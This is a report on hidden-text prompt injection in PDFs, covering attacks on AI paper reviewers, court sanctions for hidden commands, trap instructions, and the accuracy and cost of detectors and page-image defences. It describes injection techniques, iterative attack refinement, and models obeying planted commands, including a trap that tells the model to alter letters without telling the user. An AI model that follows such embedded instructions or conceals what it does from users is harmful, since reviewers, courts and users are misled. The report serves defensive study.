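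Attackers can also revise an instruction after it fails. Another study that Gharami and colleagues describe tested 100 ICLR submissions on three AI reviewers. A fixed instruction raised the scores significantly. When the researchers repeatedly revised an instruction using feedback from a substitute reviewer, it could bring ratings close to the maximum within a few rounds. The revised instructions transferred only partly to other models.

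In late 2025, Gharami and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro on 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. They asked the models to be strict. When the files contained hidden instructions, most recommendations were "weak accept" and very few were rejections. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly gave ratings between six and eight out of ten.

The study attributes this leniency to the attack, but it reports no scores for clean copies of the same papers. The conference had accepted half of them, and the earlier experiment with GPT-4o shows that a model can give high ratings without any hidden text. The results therefore don't show how much the instructions affected the scores.

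The same team built a detector that compared extracted text with OCR output and looked for wording that resembled instructions. It correctly separated ten altered files from ten clean ones. The result is promising, but the test set was very small and all the altered files came from the team itself.

#### How much resistance do newer models have?

These experiments date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so the scores cannot show how the models of late 2026 would behave. Both assistants ignored the hidden commands in Howard's November 2026 quiz, but this is weak evidence of resistance because it covers only a few commands and two assistants.

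Tests with a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Gharami and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who designed new attacks against each of 12 published defences. More than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, including some whose original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. A low failure rate in a company's own tests is therefore most informative if the testers could see how the model responded and adapt their attacks.

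Making models better at resisting commands would help most in cases like the preprints, where the text contained commands. It would help less against hidden qualifications in CVs. Liu and Ming's tests show this limit, because they misled commercial services without planting any commands.

### The documented cases

The known cases provide better evidence of attempts than of successful manipulation.

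| Case | How the author hid the text | How it came to light | Was a model influenced? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, 2025 | White or tiny type | Searches of papers | Not shown | Not reported |
| Brazilian labour court, May 2026 | White text on white | The court's AI system flagged it | Not shown | Fine of R$84,250 |
| Connecticut court, August 2026 | White, 3-point type | A person noticed extra white space | No effect on a ruling | Loss of electronic filing |
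| Tokenised-deposits report | Transparent text | A researcher converted the file to text | Possibly | Not reported |

#### Preprints with instructions for reviewers

In 2025 the journal *Nature* found 18 computer science preprints with hidden messages for AI systems, according to Lrytas. Their authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Some messages asked only for a positive review, and others asked the model not to mention weaknesses.

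Collu and colleagues note that leading conferences had accepted some of the preprints in which researchers found such instructions. Acceptance does not show that the hidden text worked, because the papers might have been accepted anyway and their reviewers may not have used a chatbot. The researchers' tests on GPT-4o make it less likely that these instructions had much effect, though reviewers could have used other models.

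#### Fines in Brazil

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished two lawyers for a hidden instruction in an employment claim. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling the country's first public precedent of this kind. The instruction told AI systems to give a superficial response and not to challenge the documents. The court concluded that the lawyers wanted to mislead any AI that the court or the opposing side used.

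The court was using Galileu, a generative AI tool for the judiciary, which identified the white text. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* cites a news report that Galileu also issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content. This is the clearest documented example of an AI system detecting an injection in real use. The accounts do not establish whether the language model recognised the command or a separate filter caught the text first. The court set the fine at 10 per cent of the claim, or about $16,000.

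Other Brazilian cases followed quickly. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported that Rondônia's bar association suspended a lawyer in June who was under investigation for hidden commands. According to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026), an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 that a lower court had imposed on another lawyer.

At the end of September, Brazil's Supreme Court dealt with a short hidden command in a document filed for a defendant in the case over the January 2023 attacks on government buildings. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the court's technical staff found the command. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000 and referred the matter to the bar association and federal prosecutors.

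The lawyer denied adding the command and said that another lawyer had prepared the document. RWA.io's chief executive similarly told Turrin that the company had not known about the hidden text in its report and was trying to find out where it came from. Turrin suspects an outside editor or formatting specialist. Neither account proves who added the text, but the person or company named on a PDF may not be the one who altered it.

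#### The Connecticut filings

In the American case, a man represented himself in a lawsuit against a medical company. In filings from late July 2026, he hid instructions for AI systems to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. Koebler reports that the court found the instructions because the documents had more white space than his other filings.

The court scheduled a hearing and warned both sides on 31 July not to conceal text. The plaintiff hid text again on 3 and 4 August, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026). The later messages included a greeting and a link to a video, and he told the judge they were a joke.

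Judge Walter Spader said in a 6 August decision that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on a ruling (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). The court punished the attempt by requiring the plaintiff to file all further documents on paper and in person. He could still hide text on the page, but a scan of the paper would not pick up text that was invisible in print.

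Connecticut's rules on AI, adopted only months earlier, require people to verify what an AI tool produces, mainly because lawyers had submitted invented cases and quotations. Spader pointed out that these rules did not cover someone who manipulates the tool's input, and so relied on the duty of honesty to the court and the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. Spader also compared the hidden text to a private message to a judge, which the other side cannot see or answer.

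#### The cases nobody has found

All four cases in the table used white, tiny or transparent text. The examples from the CV study mostly used white text on a white background or text with little contrast. None relied on a false character map or an altered reading order.

Attackers may also be using the more complex methods without being noticed. People found most of the known cases by searching for suspicious phrases, noticing white space or reading the extracted text, and the Brazilian labour court's AI system flagged white text. These checks work best on simple hiding and obvious commands. A false character map leaves no unexplained space on the page, and if it only changes one amount to another, the extracted text contains no suspicious phrase. Someone would have to compare the extracted amount with the printed page to notice the change.

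The researchers who counted hidden text in CVs call their figure a conservative lower limit. No such count exists for most other kinds of document. Reported cases can rise because more people are hiding text, more people are looking for it, or both.

### Hidden text as a trap

Some people plant hidden text to discourage or expose AI use. TrapDoc, for example, gives a language model a false version of a student's assignment. Collu and colleagues tested a similar idea for authors who suspect a reviewer will upload their paper to a chatbot.

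One trap was an instruction for the model to write its review with Cyrillic lookalikes for two common letters and not tell the user. If the reviewer copied the text into the conference's form, the author could find the unusual characters. The other trap was an instruction to mention a mathematical theorem unrelated to the paper.

| Model | Reviews with the substituted letters | Reviews that mentioned the theorem |
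|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% |
| o3 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% |

The theorem worked better with some papers than others. GPT-4o mentioned it in 80 per cent of its reviews of one theoretical paper, but in only 3 per cent of those for a paper with little theory, where the reference would have seemed out of place.

A successful trap can provide stronger evidence than software that guesses whether a person or a model wrote a text. Such software can lead to false accusations, and some conferences allow reviewers to use AI to polish their own drafts. A review that contains a specific mark planted in the PDF suggests that someone gave the paper itself to a model. Editors can apply the same trap to every submission, and Gharami and colleagues propose that editors insert it after checking each file for attacks. The researchers report no test of this part of their system.

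#### Objections to planting hidden text

Traps miss many users, so a review without the mark could still come from a model that didn't follow the instruction, or from a reviewer who rewrote the model's answer. Traps also become less reliable as models improve, because they require the model to follow a third party's hidden instruction and, in the case of the substituted letters, to do so without telling the user. A model that warned its user, as Claude did about the RWA.io report, would reveal the trap.

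A reviewer who is caught may not have broken a rule. They might have used a chatbot only to summarise the paper, and the theorem could then have ended up in a review they wrote themselves. Whether this is misconduct depends on the conference's policy. Collu and colleagues assume that the conference in this scenario has no specific policy on AI, so it is unclear what the author would be entitled to report.

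Hidden text can also reach people who are not using a language model. A screen reader may read invisible text aloud, so a blind reviewer could hear an instruction that sighted colleagues never see. The reviewer might reasonably follow it, thinking it came from the conference, and then be accused of using AI. A trap in a published paper may also affect later readers who are free to summarise it with a chatbot.

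The false suicide message was the most effective way to stop GPT-4o from writing a review, but it relied on a response that developers built for people in danger. If such messages became common in documents, developers might have to make models more suspicious of them, which could harm users who really are in danger.

Courts in Brazil have an alternative that does not require hidden text. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance from an advisory centre of the Minas Gerais courts, suggests that judges tell their AI tools to disregard commands in the parties' documents and report any they find.

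The suggested wording also tells the model to draft a section imposing the maximum fine on the party responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance's own advice that judges should never let AI decide the merits of a case and should ask a party about hidden text before imposing this kind of fine. A model can report where the hidden text is, but the file alone doesn't show whether the lawyer who signed the document also wrote the command.

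The Connecticut plaintiff also presented his hidden instructions as a kind of trap. He told Koebler that they were an audit of the court's systems: nobody would discover the text if the court used no AI, and the text would reveal any AI use. But a person found the text in a court that did not use AI to review filings. The audit could also have missed a court that did use AI, because a model might have read the instructions without following them.

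Spader did not find the explanation credible. In the passage Berman quotes, the judge said the plaintiff could have raised the possible use of AI in plain, visible words. An author or editor could likewise print a notice asking reviewers not to upload the paper. This would avoid the deception, but editors couldn't use the notice to identify reviewers who ignore it.

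## Can hidden or altered text be detected before a model reads it?

Software can find many kinds of hidden text and some kinds of altered text if it can examine the PDF itself or an image of its pages. A filter that receives only the extracted text can't check how that text looked on the page or whether it appeared there.

Murray's paper on hidden prompts prints several real injections in full for readers to study. A filter that searches extracted text for instructions to AI systems would flag each one, because the extracted string is the same whether the words are visible or hidden on the page. The filter can also miss an attack such as a false invoice total, which doesn't resemble an instruction.

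Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested PromptGuard, Meta's text-only classifier for prompt injections, on the extracted text of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and 1,946 harmless ones. It detected only 25.2 per cent of the PDFs with hidden instructions. The published scores imply that about 86 per cent of the files it flagged did contain hidden instructions, so its main weakness was missing attacks.

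### Comparing the text with the page

Murray's detector, PhantomLint, looks for words that the extractor returns but OCR can't find on the page. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the document's text into blocks and finds the area of the page that each block occupies.
2. It searches each block for passages that resemble typical injections. By default, a small language model compares them with ten sample phrases, such as requests for a good review.
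3. If it finds such a passage, it renders the block's area as an image and runs OCR on it.
4. It lists the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR output. If they overlap with the suspicious passage, it reports hidden text.

PhantomLint has to run OCR on a small area because the same words may also be visible elsewhere on the page. If it ran OCR on the whole page, it would find the visible copy and fail to flag the hidden one.

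OCR can also pick up text that people can't see. Tesseract, the program Murray used, could read white text on an almost identical white background. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. It also enlarges each page and switches on all layers before extraction, because its PDF library would otherwise skip some of the text.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents, both PDFs and web pages.

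| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files made with various hiding methods | 26 | Detected all |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | Detected all |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3 alarms, all false |

The false-alarm rate on the conference papers was about 0.092 per cent. Of the three false alarms, two came from OCR errors on non-English characters and one from a passage deliberately set in very small type.

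The perfect detection rate on real documents is less impressive than it looks, because the collection is skewed towards injections that PhantomLint can recognise. Murray started with preprints already known to contain hidden prompts, then found more documents by searching Google for phrases common in such prompts. Several of those phrases closely resemble PhantomLint's ten samples.

Murray chose the conference papers because ICML's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in them. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

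#### What the comparison misses

PhantomLint runs OCR only on blocks that already look suspicious. This saves time and prevents most OCR errors from causing false alarms, but a changed settlement amount would probably never reach the OCR step.

Removing that restriction would expose more altered text, but PhantomLint would still miss some because it looks for extracted words that are absent from the image. It can't detect a change that only reorders the visible words, so extracted text reading "Client indemnifies Contractor" would pass if the page showed "Contractor indemnifies Client". PhantomLint also doesn't report words that are visible on the page but missing from the extracted text.

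Murray's test of malicious fonts was narrow too, because it used only a font of blank glyphs. The comparison should also detect a font that displays a different word from the one stored in the PDF, but Murray did not test this.

#### The cost of rendering

On a 2021 MacBook Pro, PhantomLint took an average of 68.25 seconds per conference paper. Checking all 3,257 papers one after another would take almost 62 hours. Murray considers this acceptable, and it may be for a conference with weeks to review its submissions, but a chatbot user would notice a delay of more than a minute.

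Wermelinger compares four countermeasures and rates rendering with OCR as the slowest and most resource-intensive. A less intensive option is to render the page and remove any content that doesn't affect its appearance. This avoids OCR errors and should work on many kinds of hidden text, but it would not remove a false character map, because the text that uses the map affects the page's appearance. Wermelinger rates two other methods as fast. One checks for specific hiding techniques, and the other extracts text by position, which defends against reordering.

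### Inspecting the structure of the file

Liu and Ming built a scanner that checks for specific techniques without rendering the page. It reads the PDF's objects and drawing commands and looks for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page. Its rules cover all four families of extraction gaps:

- For replaced text, it looks for features such as ActualText that can give an extractor different words.
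- For hidden text, it checks for commands that paint nothing, switched-off layers and similar settings.
- For reading order, it looks for layouts that extractors could read in more than one way.
- For font decoding, it looks for fonts without the information needed to identify their characters.

The scanner can flag a false date as easily as a command because it doesn't search for particular words. It averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper. Rendering the same papers with Poppler and reading them with Tesseract took more than 20 seconds per paper on the same hardware.

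Each rule detected the test file for the gap it was written to find. This confirms the rules work as intended, but it doesn't measure how many new attacks they would catch. In a much smaller check against an independent set of attacks, the scanner flagged five of seven samples from PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit, an open-source collection of attack and detection tools. The two it missed used metadata and zero-width characters, which the scanner was not built to detect. The toolkit's own scanner flagged only six of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps, all of them forms of hidden text.

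#### How often ordinary files trigger the rules

Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences. They counted a finding as high-confidence if the structure directly changed the extracted text or closely matched one of their confirmed gaps.

| Rule family | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, high confidence |
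|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The font rules flagged about 320 academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings, chosen at random, and found no attacks. All 30 came from Type 3 fonts without a ToUnicode map, mostly in papers produced with TeX. A sample of this size is statistically compatible with up to about 10 per cent of the other findings being attacks, but TeX is by far the likelier explanation because it is so common in computer science.

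"High confidence" therefore means the scanner has identified a risky structure, not that someone has misused it. An extractor may guess the characters correctly when a map is missing, and ActualText may be accurate, so someone still has to compare the extracted words with the page.

The reviewers who accepted the study for a major security conference raised a related concern that the scanner's rules are fixed, so an organisation can't adjust them to reduce false alarms while missing more attacks, or the reverse. Liu and Ming have published the scanner, which helps defenders but also lets attackers test their files against it.

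### Training a detector on paired files

A trained detector scores each file, and its operator can choose the score needed to raise an alarm. However, the detector may learn to recognise how the researchers made their malicious files instead of what makes those files malicious.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed the CrackedPDFs benchmark to expose this problem. It contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. As well as the clean original, a document can have a version with hidden instructions and a matched harmless version, called a benign confounder. The confounder makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising traces of the software that generated the files.

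All versions of a document stay together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a detector could memorise a document during training and recognise its altered copy in the test.

The main detector combines the extracted text with measurements from the PDF, such as the number of off-page strings, tiny fonts and invisible rendering modes. Thienpreecha and Subramanian used F1 to compare it with simpler detectors. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

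| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of text and PDF structure | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, using structure only | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, using structure only | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, using text only | 0.390 |

A third of the test files contained injections, so a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.5. Logistic regression did no better. The structure of these files was therefore weak evidence on its own, but useful when combined with the text.

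The hybrid detector caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, which were either confounders or untouched originals. Its accuracy on the injected files and confounders alone was 95.9 per cent. If both tests used the same alarm threshold, at least 77 of the 78 false alarms were confounders, so the detector flagged about 8 per cent of the confounders and almost none of the originals. Its false-alarm rate in practice would depend heavily on how many harmless files resemble the confounders.

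The detector also scored every injected file higher than its matched, harmless confounder. This is good evidence that it learned something about the injections, but comparing matched files is easier than judging a single file without a harmless version to compare it with, as a company must.

#### A perfect score from a shortcut

Another text-only detector had a perfect score, but it had learned to rely on artificial wording that a real attacker would have no reason to use. The detector used TF-IDF, a method that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in the rest of the collection. Some of the words it relied on came from a standard marker that the researchers had wrapped around each hidden instruction to check whether extractors returned it.

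Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the known markers from the text they gave the hybrid detector and found no sign that it relied on them. They also retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, and its F1 fell to 0.500. This drop shows that the original labels were connected to something the detector could learn, but not that the same connection exists in real attacks. A detector that relied on a leftover marker would show the same drop, because shuffling breaks the marker's connection with the labels.

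#### Attacks missing from the training data

The hybrid detector did well on several attack families that the researchers left out of its training, but not all. On acrostics, it did slightly worse than guessing, as described in the section on reading order. For instructions hidden in microscopic glyphs, it always scored the altered file above its own confounder, but its F1 against the full set of harmless files was low. The tiny glyphs apparently raised its scores, but not enough to separate the altered files from the harmless ones.

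All the injected messages were instructions, such as ones meant to obtain private data or steer a summary, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a detector could recognise a hidden false fact. It also contains no scanned documents and no files that attackers adapted to avoid detection.

### How many alarms would be genuine?

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and 10 are malicious. If Liu and Ming's font rules catch all 10 and falsely flag 6.81 per cent of the other 9,990, they flag about 690 papers in total, of which only 1.4 per cent are malicious.

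The general formula is:

`share of genuine alarms = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)`

`p` is the share of files that are malicious, `d` is the share of malicious files the detector catches, and `f` is the share of harmless files it flags. The table applies the formula to several detectors, assuming each catches all ten malicious papers.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of genuine alarms |
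|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ming's font rules | 6.81% | 680 | 1.4% |
| The hybrid detector from CrackedPDFs | 4.01% | 400 | 2.4% |
| PhantomLint | 0.092% | 9 | 52% |
| Liu and Ming's hidden-text rules, high confidence | 0.04% | 4 | 71% |

The detectors look for different attacks, and their false-alarm rates come from different documents, so they can't be ranked on these results. The hybrid detector's rate comes from a test in which half the harmless files were confounders. The rate for the hidden-text rules is based on only about two flagged papers, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

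How useful a detector is depends as much on the share of malicious files as on the detector itself, so one that is useful to a recruiter could be a nuisance to a conference. In the large collection of real CVs, about 1 per cent contained hidden injections. At that rate, if a detector caught them all and had a false-alarm rate of 4.01 per cent, about 20 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Liu and Ming recommend their scanner for choosing which files need a closer check, not for rejecting files automatically. In the conference example, scanning all 10,000 papers would take less than 50 minutes at the speed they measured. Running OCR on the 690 papers that the font rules flagged would take about four more hours, while running it on every paper would take more than 55 hours. But the slower check would never examine an attack that the scanner missed.

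### Filters built into extractors

An extractor is a good place to filter text because it already has the text's coordinates, size and rendering settings. According to LangChain's *OpenDataLoader PDF integration*, OpenDataLoader has filters for hidden text, off-page text, tiny text and hidden layers, and a developer can switch off any of them.

Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader's default configuration, and the results only partly matched its documentation.

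| Content that OpenDataLoader says it removes | Result in Liu and Ming's test |
|---|---|
| Transparent text | Still extracted |
| Text with a font size of zero | Removed text with a size close to zero |
| Off-page content | Still extracted |
| Suspicious invisible layers | Removed text on a switched-off layer |

The cause of the two failures is unclear. The versions may differ, or the filters may recognise only some ways of making text transparent or placing it off the page. Either way, a developer who relied on the documentation would have expected protection that the tested software did not provide.

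OpenDataLoader was exposed to 11 of the 25 gaps, and eight of those 11 involved hidden text. It also returned no usable text for the font-decoding gaps, so a model would have received neither the wrong words nor the visible ones.

Better visibility filters could close the eight hidden-text gaps, but they would not catch visible text that the extractor decodes incorrectly or puts in the wrong order.

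Filters also need to check text in pieces small enough to catch a few hidden characters within a visible line, which Kimi's filter often missed.

### Why not delete all hidden text?

Many legitimate PDFs contain invisible text. Wermelinger calls invisible content "omnipresent" in the format and gives scanned documents and accessibility features as examples. Rejecting every file with hidden text would therefore block many ordinary scans.

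Some extractors keep invisible text by default for this reason. According to Apryse's *Command-Line Summary for PDF2Text*, the tool keeps text in rendering mode 3 unless the user chooses to remove it. A separate option removes text covered by images or rectangles, but Apryse leaves it off by default because it slightly slows extraction.

Ignoring hidden text by default can also cause problems, because a scanned PDF's only searchable text may be hidden. IBM's eDiscovery Analyzer, which searches collections of documents for legal cases, does not index hidden text unless someone changes a setting. IBM's *Indexing text in OCR-generated PDF documents* warns that users may be able to search a scanned file in an ordinary PDF viewer but not find its text in eDiscovery Analyzer. A legal team could miss relevant evidence as a result.

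A filter could keep invisible text only where it matches the scanned image, but legitimate OCR text is often poor and may only roughly match the page, according to a description on SemanticDiff of a change to the document converter Unstructured. That change uses invisible text as a sign that a passage came from OCR, not as a sign of an attack. A security check that ran OCR again could find many harmless differences between the new text and the old, and allowing for them would make it easier for an attacker to change a single digit unnoticed.

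Pages that mix scanned and digital text are harder still. The test file for that change is a scan with one ordinary line of text at the bottom, so classifying the whole page as either scanned or digital would be wrong for part of it.

A hidden instruction to an AI system may be allowed. Willison (2025) quotes an ICML statement that calls hidden prompts misconduct if authors intend them to obtain a favourable review, but accepts prompts meant to detect reviewers who use language models. Murray found a preprint with a prompt of the permitted kind. A detector can correctly report both kinds, but the conference still has to read the prompts to decide whether the author broke its rules.

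An extractor could keep hidden text and label it as invisible, rather than deleting it or presenting it as part of the visible page. A search tool could then use that text to index a scanned contract, while an invoice system could ignore any payment amount that appears only in hidden text. This would help only if the later software kept the labels.

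## Does reading the page as an image solve the problem?

Software that reads only an image of the page cannot receive text that the page doesn't show. This blocks most attacks on PDF text extraction as long as the software keeps using the image, but it doesn't block instructions printed visibly on the page.

### What the image keeps out

An OCR program or vision model reads the rendered image of the page. It doesn't use character codes or ActualText, so a false ToUnicode map or a missing font entry can't change the words it reads. Transparent text, off-page text and text on a switched-off layer don't appear in the image. The software still has to infer the reading order from the layout and may get it wrong, but an attacker can't change the result just by rearranging the drawing commands.

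Liu and Ming regard rendering the page as the strongest defence against these attacks if a service applies it consistently. Luo and colleagues found that their altered fonts did not fool systems that used OCR, and they recommend rendering followed by computer vision wherever security matters.

The image has to come from the PDF page itself. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related defence called Pictionary, which turns untrusted text, such as an email, into an image so that a model is less likely to obey the text. If a developer used Pictionary on text already extracted from a PDF, the image would show any hidden sentences in plain black letters along with the rest.

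### When a service stops using the image

None of the 25 extraction gaps worked on Gemini 3's web chat when Liu and Ming uploaded one-page files. They then added harmless pages before the altered page in each file.

| Pages in the file | Replaced text (3 gaps) | Hidden text (11) | Reading order (3) | Font decoding (8) | Total (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

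Liu and Ming could not see inside the service, but it appears to have switched from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. They suggest cost as a likely reason, because every extra page needs rendering and vision processing. The web chat was more exposed with the long file than Google's API had been with one-page files, where 12 gaps worked.

The service gave users no sign of the change, so someone who tested it with a short file would have wrongly concluded that it was safe for a long one. The sender of a PDF decides how long it is, so an attacker can turn off a protection that depends on length. Long contracts and reports are also the documents people have most reason to hand to a model instead of reading themselves.

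Anthropic says its Claude app uses only the text of PDFs longer than 100 pages. A user who knows the limit can split a long contract into shorter files so that the app also reads the pages as images. A service could also refuse a longer file, or warn the user that it read only the stored text.

### What page images cost

Plain extraction is much faster than reading the page as an image. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tested 21 PDF parsers on the same 100 pages. PyMuPDF4LLM, which reads the stored text, finished in about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. LightOnOCR, a small vision model that did well in the tests, took about 30 minutes on a powerful consumer graphics card.

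Prices for commercial services vary widely. The table shows what a 120-page document would cost to process, based on the March 2026 list prices in the OCR paper *DharmaOCR* (2026) and Horn and Keuper's approximate costs for the Gemini models.

| Service | Price | Cost for 120 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Textract or Google Vision | $1.50 per 1,000 pages | $0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.57 per 100 pages | $0.68 |
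| Google Document AI's generative extractor | $30 per 1,000 pages | $3.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $10 per 100 pages | $12.00 |

These amounts are small for one contract but not for a free chatbot with a billion users. Waiting time matters too. In *RealDocBench* (2026), a test on documents from regulated industries, Microsoft's Azure service took 6.5 seconds to process a page and was 89.1 per cent accurate. The most accurate system, from Extend, took 13.7 seconds and reached 96.0 per cent.

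The extra work doesn't always produce better answers. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2026) measured accuracy and energy use for small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The table compares two models of similar size from the same family, one reading text prepared by Docling and the other reading page images. Accuracy is the share of answered fields that were exactly right, and energy is in milliwatt-hours (mWh) per page.

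| Documents | Text from Docling | Page images |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts created on a computer | 75.4%, 5.0 mWh | 70.1%, 8.1 mWh |
| Scanned registration forms | 56.1%, 19.5 mWh | 65.6%, 12.2 mWh |

Page images worked better on the forms, where the position of a value shows what it means and Docling had to run OCR anyway. On the contracts, reading the stored text used less energy and gave more accurate answers, although the vision model was given only the first ten pages of each contract, so it may have missed some answers. DeepSeek-OCR 2, a large OCR model, used 50 times as much energy per contract page as Docling, but the choice of parser changed the accuracy of the general-purpose text models by no more than six points.

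An organisation that handles ordinary contracts would therefore be paying for page images mainly as a security measure.

### What the image loses

Tables are a strong reason to read pages as images. Horn and Keuper placed 451 tables from real research papers on their test pages and had a language model score each extracted copy out of ten. The scores correlated closely with people's ratings (0.93, where 1 is perfect). Gemini 3 Pro, reading images, averaged 9.55, while PyMuPDF4LLM averaged 5.25. But one vision model, olmOCR-2-7B, averaged only 4.05, and even the Gemini 3 models sometimes altered a value or attached it to the wrong heading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often left out whole tables while copying others almost perfectly.

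Models copy most words correctly from page images, but they make more mistakes with exact strings. Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to copy rendered pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99.4 per cent of all words right, but only 92.7 per cent of those containing a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Many errors were in long numbers, where models miscounted zeros or swapped digits. In an airline record, Haiku also turned the 5 in a code into an S. Text extraction from an unaltered file would have returned the right character. These errors are a drawback in a defence against prompt injection, because they affect the kinds of details an attacker may want to change, such as account numbers and prices.

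Computer code is affected most, because an edit fails if the model misquotes even one character of the line it is replacing. When Zhang and colleagues gave Haiku images instead of text, the share of its edits that failed because the quoted line couldn't be found rose from 0.8 to 37.4 per cent. Haiku could retry failed edits, and its overall success rate fell by nine percentage points.

Some useful content never appears on the page. A PDF can store a link's destination separately from the words a reader clicks, so an image of the page may show "see the full terms" without the address. The image also lacks the structure tree, ActualText and any written descriptions of pictures. A vision model can describe a chart, but it can't recover numbers that the author put only in the written description.

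A model that reads the page as an image can tell blind readers which words sighted readers see, and so expose false replacement text that a screen reader would speak aloud. But it would miss descriptions that the author added to help blind readers.

### Instructions in plain sight

An attacker can print an instruction on a page that people are unlikely to read, such as page 87 of an appendix. Rendering the page as an image preserves the instruction because it is part of the visible document.

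Models seem less likely to follow instructions in images than in text. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often, although they almost always followed the image instruction when it was the only one. The researchers suggest that developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with text, and treat images mainly as material to describe.

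They then tested Pictionary against attacks from two automated systems and seven experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. The models acted as banking assistants with access to tools. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the collected attacks succeeded.

| Model | Untrusted material as text | Untrusted material as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
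| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit of Pictionary ranged from very large to almost none. It was small for Opus and GPT-5.5, which already resisted most attacks in text. It may also shrink as developers train models to operate computers from screenshots. Training three open models on harmless instructions presented as images made attacks through images 13 to 19 percentage points more successful. Pictionary also adds no protection if the attacker's material is already an image, such as a scanned PDF.

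In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used documents closer to ordinary reports and papers. They placed visible commands in 191 sources and gave six models each source both as text and as page images. The commands asked the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. For every model, the first two commands succeeded less often with images than with text. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, still replaced its answer in 78 per cent of image trials, compared with 99 per cent of text trials.

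The models had often read the commands they ignored. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out about 98 per cent of the formatting commands from the images, but carried out only 58 per cent. Larger print or sharper images increased how often Qwen followed the commands by more than 25 points in some tests. At the coarsest setting, Qwen also answered ordinary questions less accurately, so a service can't simply blur the images to stop it following injected commands.

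OCR and direct image reading both keep out hidden text, but they differ in how well they protect against instructions visible on the page. In tests with the marker and formatting commands, Qwen followed 71.0 per cent of those in the original text and 1.1 per cent of those in page images. When Qwen received OCR text from the same images, it followed 41.8 per cent. A service that converts its images back into text therefore loses much of any resistance its model has to instructions in images.

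### Print that people overlook

A machine can recover print too faint for a person to notice. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, shows an image that looks blank but contains text GPT-4o could read. Murray had the same problem with Tesseract. Similarly, a service that renders pages at high resolution to read footnotes accurately may also recover a line of tiny print that looks like a speck of dirt to a person.

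A service can reduce this risk by rendering pages roughly as a person would see them and flagging words that only a more sensitive reading picks up.

Resizing can introduce a different mismatch, because a pattern that looks like texture in a large picture can form letters when software shrinks it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made 300 such pictures and tested four commercial models on them. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction in the smaller version but not at 512 by 512 pixels.

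| Width and height after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
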